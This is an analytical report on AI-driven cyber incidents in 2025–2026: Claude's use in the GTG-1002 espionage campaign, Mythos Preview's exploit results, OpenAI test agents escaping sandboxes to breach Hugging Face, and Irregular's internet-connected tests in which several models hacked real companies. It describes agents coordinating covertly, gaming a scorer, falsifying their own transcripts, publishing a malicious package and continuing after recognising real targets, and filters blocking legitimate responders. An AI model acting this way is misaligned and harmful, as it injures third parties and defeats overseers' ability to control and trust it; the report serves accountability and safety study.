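Anthropic's evidence for the attribution included the hidden network that the attackers used to reach Claude and a list of targets that fitted Chinese intelligence interests. Anthropic also noted that the operators worked office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence because an attacker can fake them, but Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose. Even if the attribution were wrong, Anthropic could still be right that someone had used Claude to attack these organisations.

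Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does benefit if governments see its models as powerful and its safeguards as necessary, but LeCun worked for a competitor, so both sides had a stake. Anthropic's motive to exaggerate also isn't much evidence that it made up its account. It said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities, any of whom could have contradicted it. It also admitted that attackers had misused its product for up to two weeks before it noticed.

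Official bodies soon repeated the account. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) called the incident consequential for American security when it asked Anthropic to testify, but it was relying on Anthropic's findings. The non-profit organisation MITRE added the campaign to ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* supplies the list of techniques that djnn had found missing, but every technique cites the same reference and the details match Anthropic's report, so neither source is independent confirmation. The campaign very probably happened. The main reason to think so is that the victims and authorities could easily have exposed a false account. It is harder to judge from what Anthropic published whether the Chinese state was behind it.

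### How much did Claude do by itself?

Anthropic's best-known figure was that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In the full report, this is a share of "tactical work", which Anthropic estimated from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. Anthropic's shorter web post applies the figure to the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, described it to Congress in December 2025 as a share of the campaign's tasks (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic didn't publish a count for any of these versions.

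The AI's share of an attack depends heavily on how it is measured. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes while Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, so the operator's share of the working time was between 1 and 14 per cent. But the operator still had to approve the attack before Claude went ahead. Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign had perhaps four to six such decisions. If Claude takes 45 steps and a person makes five decisions, Claude has done 90 per cent of the steps but still needed the person to complete the attack.

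A figure for the share of tactical work also seems to exclude the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built it and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. He called the campaign the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but said it was not fully automatic.

The specialists quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about how much this mattered. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 per cent figure and thought existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible, including the invented credentials and the low success rate, but suspected some overstatement. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University,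 agreed that the attacks were trivial but said some critics had overlooked the important part, which was that an AI had largely coordinated them.

Wilkes's argument is the stronger one if Claude did what Anthropic reported. An ordinary script can scan a network, but it can't write an exploit for a flaw it has just found or decide which stolen documents would interest a spy. Nobody outside Anthropic could judge how well Claude did these things. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign, then listed what was missing, including how often people had stepped in and which tasks AI had really accelerated. Settling the matter would require those details.

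Anthropic also used Claude's speed as proof of its autonomy. The web post originally gave a peak rate of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script can easily match it, so speed alone doesn't show that an AI was making the decisions.

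It's also unclear whether the operators' approvals reflect limits in Claude's abilities. The operators may have kept control because they couldn't trust Claude to continue alone, or because an attack on the wrong system could have exposed them. If they were being cautious, Claude might have been able to do more on its own than it did in the campaign.

Anthropic's later cases show the same division of labour. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes, while people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The report also gives more of the detail that critics had asked for, naming malware, a web domain and some operators' aliases. This makes Anthropic's general account from 2025 easier to believe, but it doesn't establish whether AI did 90 per cent or 50 per cent of the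 work in the GTG-1002 campaign.

### Did the campaign change the risk to ordinary organisations?

Daniel Card, a British security consultant, didn't think most organisations should worry about AI first. In comments quoted by The Stack, he pointed out that many still use terrible passwords, leave known servers unpatched and get breached by attackers using simple scripts. Beaumont's point about ordinary techniques suggests something similar, since being able to detect those techniques still helped protect a company, and companies that couldn't detect them were already vulnerable.

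Anthropic argued that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had fallen and that less experienced groups could now potentially carry them out. GTG-1002 is poor evidence for the claim about less experienced groups, because it was well resourced and had the skill to build the framework. Graham was more careful in his written testimony. He said the campaign showed that current models could help dedicated, sophisticated groups, and acknowledged that it had used no fundamentally new techniques.

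A better argument for a change in risk is that AI can let attackers make more attempts, even if they use only familiar techniques. Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator using Claude could do the work of a ten-person team. Suppose a group could previously attack three organisations a month and can now attack 30, and one attempt in eight succeeds in both cases. Its expected number of successful intrusions per month rises from about 0.4 to nearly four, even though each target is as well defended as before.

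Michael Coates, a former head of security at Mozilla who now invests in security companies, told the same hearing that small businesses, hospitals and schools would increasingly face the kind of attacks once reserved for critical infrastructure. He may be right, but GTG-1002 isn't evidence either way, because its targets were large companies and governments, which Chinese spies would have wanted to attack anyway.

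Rob T. Lee, who heads research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, raised another concern in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. He argued that the early stages of the attack took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the targets couldn't see them. The targets couldn't see the planning or the writing of exploits, but attackers have always done those things out of sight. When Claude scanned a company's servers, the traffic still reached the company, which could have detected it.

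Lee's other argument was that AI-driven attacks are at least 47 times faster than human ones. SANS had calculated a speed-up of 120 to 158 times and said it halved this to be conservative. That would give 60 to 79, so it isn't clear where 47 came from. The calculation also used other tests rather than measurements from GTG-1002. Lee repeated Anthropic's mistaken request rate a month after Anthropic had corrected it, and said all the targets were American, although Anthropic had described targets in several countries. These errors don't refute his wider point that defenders need faster tools.

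By September 2026 there was better evidence that the method had spread. Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated was using it, from state services to lone individuals, and that free frameworks such as PentAGI gave anyone much of the same capability. This supports the prediction about less experienced groups more directly than the original campaign did. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and said they weren't typical, so an ordinary company can't use them to estimate how much its own chance of a breach has risen.

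### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had used Mythos Preview over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical. They were in every major operating system and browser, as well as other important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave technical details of some of the flaws. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers called the model a watershed and that the model needed no human help after an initial prompt.

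The claim about exploits was more worrying. Attackers have always lost time between finding a bug and making use of it, as Help Net Security explained in *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit, then combine these into a complete attack. They called this a step-change over earlier models and one of the main reasons for restricting access.

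Anthropic therefore offered the model only through Project Glasswing, whose members included the security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Palo Alto Networks' early tests led Lee Klarich to call the newest models a turning point.

Other vendors repeated the claim. SOCRadar's *Claude Mythos Preview Signals a New Phase for AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) relayed Anthropic's results and drew the conclusion stated in its title. Such articles add no new evidence, because they all depend on the same tests by Anthropic.

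### Could outsiders confirm the Mythos Preview results?

Sceptics could point to a disputed claim from 2024, when Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, said the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. The Stack recalled that the security researcher Sean Heelan examined the published example and found that Opus had apparently invented both the bug and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

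Ontinue, itself a security vendor, raised the commercial objection in *The Scariest Thing About Anthropic Is How Well they make Fear Resonate*. It argued that warnings about a model's danger also advertise the model, because buyers infer that anything so dangerous must be useful, and that Anthropic then releases the model anyway. The last claim doesn't fit Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept off general sale, though a restricted launch with famous partners can still be good publicity.

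Outsiders couldn't easily check the thousands of zero-days. According to daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's technical post, more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched. Anthropic had a good reason not to publish those, since attackers could have used them. The software's maintainers could confirm individual flaws, and other researchers can examine each one once a fix is public, but until then most readers have to take the total on trust.

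Outside tests confirmed much of the claim about exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5.4 on ExploitGym, which supports Anthropic's claim of a large improvement over earlier models, although Anthropic helped produce that result. AISI's trials on a simulated corporate network are more independent evidence that the model can carry out a long attack.

These tests are also better evidence of autonomy than GTG-1002 was, because the agents worked without an operator approving each stage, while the spies made several decisions themselves. But people still chose the task, and ExploitGym starts from a known flaw, so its results are weak evidence of how reliably Mythos Preview finds unknown flaws.

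### What a flood of new vulnerabilities means for ordinary organisations

Anthropic's count may be right, but most breaches don't begin with a software flaw. Coates cited Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20 per cent of cases. If better exploits doubled the number of those breaches and changed nothing else, the total would rise by 20 per cent. That increase would be serious, but much smaller than a reader might expect from a model that can break into every major operating system.

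Coates also showed why an organisation may suffer even when defenders find a flaw first. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the vulnerabilities in devices at the edge of their networks, and that the median fix took 32 days. Attackers could begin mass exploitation of flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in a median of five days. Glasswing might produce thousands of patches, but attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so a hospital that takes a month to install it could be worse off in the meantime. Similarly, according to daily.dev's summary, Anthropic argued that attackers might benefit during a transitional period and defenders in the long run.

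Five months later, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models. The only misuse case involving them was an attempt at distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. This suggests that restricted access and safeguards worked, at least as far as Anthropic could see. None of the feared attacks using Mythos Preview had appeared in Anthropic's records, so the model's effect on real breaches was still largely a forecast.

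Withholding one model could delay such attacks only until other models caught up. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 was capturing nearly as many flags on ExploitGym as the withheld model. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 far more widely, relying on filters to keep ordinary customers from using that ability.

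## What did outside advisers establish about the attack on Hugging Face?

Outside researchers established that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The researchers did not examine why OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible, and most of what is known about the delay comes from OpenAI. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings, but OpenAI's report doesn't show which ones the firm confirmed.

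### The test and the escape

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it.

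Each agent was supposed to work alone in its sandbox and install software through OpenAI's internal package server, Artifactory, made by JFrog. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents used this server to leave each other messages. They also broke out of their sandboxes through it and had reached the public internet by 8 July.

Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. In OpenAI's own trials, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers get.

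Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the two non-profits that OpenAI brought in, give a higher figure for impossible tasks in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They report that the benchmark's creators think 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check which flaw an agent had used, so some tasks that OpenAI counts as solved may be impossible by the intended route.

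### The intrusion

Once online, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their tests. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and used it as an outside base. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

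On 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal some of its credentials. Later that day another agent ran commands on a server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By 13 July they had run code on 41 production dataset workers, the processes that handle uploaded data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

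It is less clear how much customer data they reached. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* relays Hugging Face's July finding that the only customer content accessed was the ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI's August report also describes private files from another hacking benchmark, CyberGym, including one from a user's account. Hugging Face may have counted these among the five datasets, or OpenAI may have found more.

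Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. That restraint limited the harm, but a criminal with the same access could have stolen or altered much more.

### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

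Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack from end to end, but that it didn't know whose system it was. It suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists, whom it did not name.

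On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The public then had no reason to suspect a safety test.

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, where agents were still carrying out break-ins. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same.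 His timeline draws on OpenAI's 5 August talk at Black Hat, a security conference.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it was responsible for the attack and said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true but gave too favourable an impression. The alert concerned a break-in at OpenAI and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to attribute the attack.

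### Why commercial models refused to help the responders

Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked their requests. To reconstruct an attack, responders have to submit the attacker's real commands and exploit code, which can look just like a request from someone preparing an attack. Hugging Face said the filters couldn't distinguish responders from attackers.

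The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this work, which usually takes days, took hours. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and attack data from leaving the company.

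The lesson suits Hugging Face's business of hosting open models, but Wijk and colleagues ran into the same obstacle when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records. OpenAI switched off the filters for them, a step they called crucial to their work. An ordinary company in the middle of a breach can't count on such help. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme exists partly to provide it, and OpenAI added Hugging Face after the attack.

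The practical advice is to arrange access to a suitable model before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns companies not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models. This incident gives a good reason to keep them, because Wijk and colleagues thought that OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions if they had been on.

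### Reconciling the figures

The published figures for the attack measure different things. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from 9 to 13 July, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board by the end of 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

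The average of about 25 actions per agent (17,600 actions divided by 700 agents) is not very informative, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover and some agents were far more active than others.

The dates differ for a similar reason. Wijk and colleagues focused on the period from 7 July, when the test runs began. Hugging Face's count starts on 9 July, when agents took over the Modal customer's application, and is based partly on logs recovered from that application. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own production systems to 11–13 July.

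Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number of agents that had collaborated on the board in the thousands, which is too high. Tens of thousands of agents took the test, but most never joined the main board.

In *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, an outside threat-intelligence firm reported finding two public repositories where the agents stored their files. It retrieved 510 of 544 items, which the agents had uploaded between 17:02 UTC on 11 July and 01:39 the next morning. Those times are consistent with OpenAI's timeline, which puts the first command on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 on 11 July and the first administrator-level access to a cluster at around midnight. The uploads span less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, but the firm didn't need either company's permission to collect this evidence.

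### Who investigated, and on what terms

The investigators had different jobs, and what they could publish varied as much as what they could see.

| | Hugging Face's own team | CrowdStrike | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Contain the intrusion and reconstruct it | Validate OpenAI's key findings and help identify changes | Answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour |
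| Access | Its own systems, plus logs from the agents' outside base | Not stated in OpenAI's report | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the main message board and OpenAI researchers |
| Payment | Investigated its own breach | Terms not stated | No fee, but about $400,000 in credits to run OpenAI's models |
| Control over publication | Hugging Face | Not stated | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
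| Output | A disclosure on 16 July and a technical timeline on 27 July | No separately identified findings in OpenAI's report | A 91-page report on 26 August |

OpenAI's report also lists CrowdStrike among the experts it retained to assist its outside lawyers. American companies often hire breach investigators through lawyers, partly because this can help keep the findings confidential if someone sues. OpenAI doesn't say whether this was one of its reasons.

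CrowdStrike's involvement probably makes a major error in OpenAI's forensic account less likely, since the firm reconstructs intrusions professionally. But OpenAI's report doesn't say what CrowdStrike inspected, whether it disagreed with anything, or which of the planned changes it suggested. The mention of CrowdStrike therefore isn't evidence for any particular claim in the report, whatever the firm has said publicly since.

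Much more is known about the other engagement because METR and Redwood secured the right to describe its scope and terms. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. OpenAI had found these with a simple search for agents that used the main board.

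The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated from this sample that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, though small parts of many transcripts were missing. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't hide a large part of the agents' activity on the board during those days.

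The free credits are a weak financial incentive, because the investigators spent them on analysing OpenAI's data. A bigger concern is that developers decide whether to grant access next time. The investigators acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

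### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues found that the models attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to avoid being failed for cheating on the test. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both said in July that the motive was to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. Most of their joint effort then went into getting around that check, and they hoped other test runs stored on Hugging Face would show them how it worked.

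OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags would have passed and the agents had no need to attack another company.

OpenAI's report, published the same day, still described the agents as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues have better evidence on this point because they had the agents' recorded reasoning and traced how the attack grew out of earlier attempts to trick the scorer. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes METR as saying this was only the most common reason agents joined, and the agents did take solutions from Hugging Face.

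This motive also makes such attacks harder to foresee. A company can guess that a criminal will want its customers' payment details, but it is unlikely to expect an agent to look for clues about how someone else grades a test.

The July accounts also gave little idea of how many agents were involved. Hugging Face had referred to "the agent" and OpenAI to a combination of models. The investigators found that hundreds of agents had divided up the work, and that one of them sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

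Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain false entries. All those the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning about them always concerned the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators couldn't rule out having missed subtler falsification. An agent's own transcript may therefore be unreliable, and forensic teams need to check it against other logs.

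### The warning signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report contains most of what is known about the weeks before the attack. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found that agents had been accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped.

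On 4 July the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. The responders took it down, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

The decision to resume is the hardest to defend. In May and June, staff might have thought they were seeing odd behaviour by a few agents. By 5 July, they knew that agents under test had taken over a server that many sandboxes shared. OpenAI fixed the flaw and told the vendor, as a company would with an ordinary software flaw. That was sensible but not enough, because the agents were still looking for ways out and soon found another flaw.

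OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise at the time how significant the message board was. It also concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read its models' reasoning during tests. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents stated their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and checking its remedies was outside the scope of METR and Redwood's review.

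The same caution applies to OpenAI's reassurance about its products. In preliminary experiments, the company found that the standard instructions and software around its released models could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. If that result holds up, the incident is stronger evidence of the risk from a developer's own tests than of the risk from an ordinary customer's agent.

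OpenAI also found that its training had encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment also became more common during one of the research model's training runs. METR and Redwood didn't investigate training, so OpenAI is the only source for this, though it had little reason to invent findings that reflect badly on it.

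### Did OpenAI set the terms of its own inquiry?

Critics argued that OpenAI shouldn't get credit for an independent investigation when it had chosen the dates, agreed to only seven questions and kept the power to remove material. The dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials from OpenAI's security-monitoring tool.

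The seven questions included which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they hid their actions. The questions didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how extensive the security compromise was or how well OpenAI responded. The investigators also couldn't look into whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

The outside advisers had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They could read what the model had done, but they could not run it again to see whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

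The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because they had over a thousand transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators said they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them. With more time, they could have checked more by hand.

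OpenAI gave reasons for some of these terms. It told the investigators that it chose 26 June because agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates are sensible limits for a study of the attack, but not for an inquiry into why OpenAI failed to prevent it. OpenAI cited intellectual property for several redactions, including details of how it trained and used the research model. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version of the report. OpenAI's own report doesn't discuss whether these terms were too narrow.

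The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their published account of the agents' motive also differed from OpenAI's, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI dictated the findings. OpenAI itself disclosed much of the embarrassing material that the investigators weren't allowed to examine.

The investigators could also have been biased towards overstating what the agents did. One of them called the incident a major warning shot in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR and Redwood both exist to study risks of this kind, so they might be quicker than most to see coordination and deception in confusing records. The investigators also worried that GPT-5.6 Sol's output made the agents seem more impressive and better organised than they were.

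The criticism is therefore right that the inquiry was limited, but it gives little reason to doubt what the investigators did find. METR itself wants outside experts to have broader access in future, including the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report and did not respond when Forlini asked about it. According to a summary by Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they took another route. This rules out the simplest explanation, that OpenAI had told the agents to do whatever it took. The exact wording could still show whether the prompt mentioned staying inside the sandbox.

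OpenAI also withheld the name of a second service, which it called "Organization 1", where agents used someone's exposed credentials to store files. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to that service beyond the use of one account.

State officials may obtain more information. Axios reported in late August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents. Such documents could show who decided on 27 June that the test did not need to stop, and what the people who restarted testing on 7 July knew about the agents' behaviour.

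## Why did tests run by an outside firm break into real companies?

Models broke into real companies during the tests because Irregular had left the tests connected to the internet, while the models' instructions said there was no connection. When a search led a model to a real system, the model usually treated it as part of the exercise and attacked it. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all did this, starting in April 2026, and the fault became known only in late July.

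### From a fictional target to a real one

Anthropic found the fault after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, all involving Irregular's test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them.

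Each incident began as a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm knew that the machines were online, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between them.

Both the open connection and the false statement in the prompt mattered. An agent told it has no internet access has some reason to think a live website is simulated, especially since testers deliberately make their simulated targets look real.

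In one scenario, Irregular invented a company name that matched a real web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considered this incident's impact the most serious of the three.

The name had nothing to do with the other two cases. In one, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions for new programmers, which told them to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. A PyPI account required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so the model looked for a free number and then for money to buy one. When that failed, it found an email provider that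 didn't require one.

The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude's code sent back the company's credentials, which Claude used to get further into the company's systems.

In the remaining incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target and scanned roughly 9,000 others. It broke into one company's public-facing application using well-known techniques, such as reading credentials from an exposed debug page.

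A better name would therefore have prevented only one of the three incidents, while closing the internet connection would have prevented all of them.

### What the developers disclosed

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case two days later. In its account, published on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described the same misconfiguration and a matching name but didn't say which model was involved.

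Meta confirmed its own case the next day, Reuters reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Willison (2026) quoted a CNN report in which a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that Muse Spark had exploited a security vulnerability. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identified the version as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited an unnamed source who said the model had changed the company's internal systems.

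Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May. Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly took no information from them.

| Developer and date of disclosure | Model | Organisations affected | Reported harm | Did the target's name match a real one? |
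|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7 | One | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data | Yes |
| Anthropic, 30 July | Claude Mythos 5 | One security company, besides the other systems that ran the package | Took the company's credentials and used them to go further into its systems | No |
| Anthropic, 30 July | Internal research model | One | Broke into a public-facing application, then stopped | No |
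| OpenAI, 4 August | Not named | One | Found and used credentials to operate the website; Irregular found no impact beyond the site's own data | Yes |
| Meta, 5 August | Muse Spark 1.1 | One | Exploited a vulnerability and, according to one unnamed source, changed internal systems | Meta did not say |
| Google, 18 September | Gemini | Three | Guessed a password at one and used exposed credentials at the others; reportedly took no information | In one case of three |

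In the other two Gemini cases, the model searched the web for the fictional company's name and found public repositories containing other companies' credentials. Meta's case probably involved the matching-name scenario, because Irregular wrote in August that this scenario had affected "a few" of its customers, and only three customers had made disclosures by then.

The table adds up to eight organisations, but the real number is probably lower, since Irregular said that different models had attacked the same domain. If the OpenAI and Meta cases and one case each at Anthropic and Google all involved that domain, the total is five. Irregular hasn't published a count. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says that Anthropic later reported a fourth hacking incident, but doesn't link it to a particular tester.

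### Did the models stop when they saw that the targets were real?

Some models recognized that the system was real, but only after breaking in. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually stated this in its recorded reasoning. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the runs when it discovered that the company was real.

Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet wasn't real, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The research model stopped when it found that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the challenge.

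Anthropic saw a pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. That warning deserves more weight than the pattern because the evidence for the research model is a single run, in which it had already scanned thousands of systems and compromised one.

Google said that Gemini had stopped in all three of its cases, so its safety checks had worked as intended, and gave this as a reason for not announcing the cases. This is a poor reason, because a model that stops after guessing a password has still broken in. Google learned of the May breaches from Irregular in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, so its own monitoring had apparently missed them for two months.

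### Irregular's statements in early August

In Irregular's first public statements, a spokesperson called the three cases known at the time "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said they involved neither a sandbox escape nor "a sophisticated cyber action". The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues".

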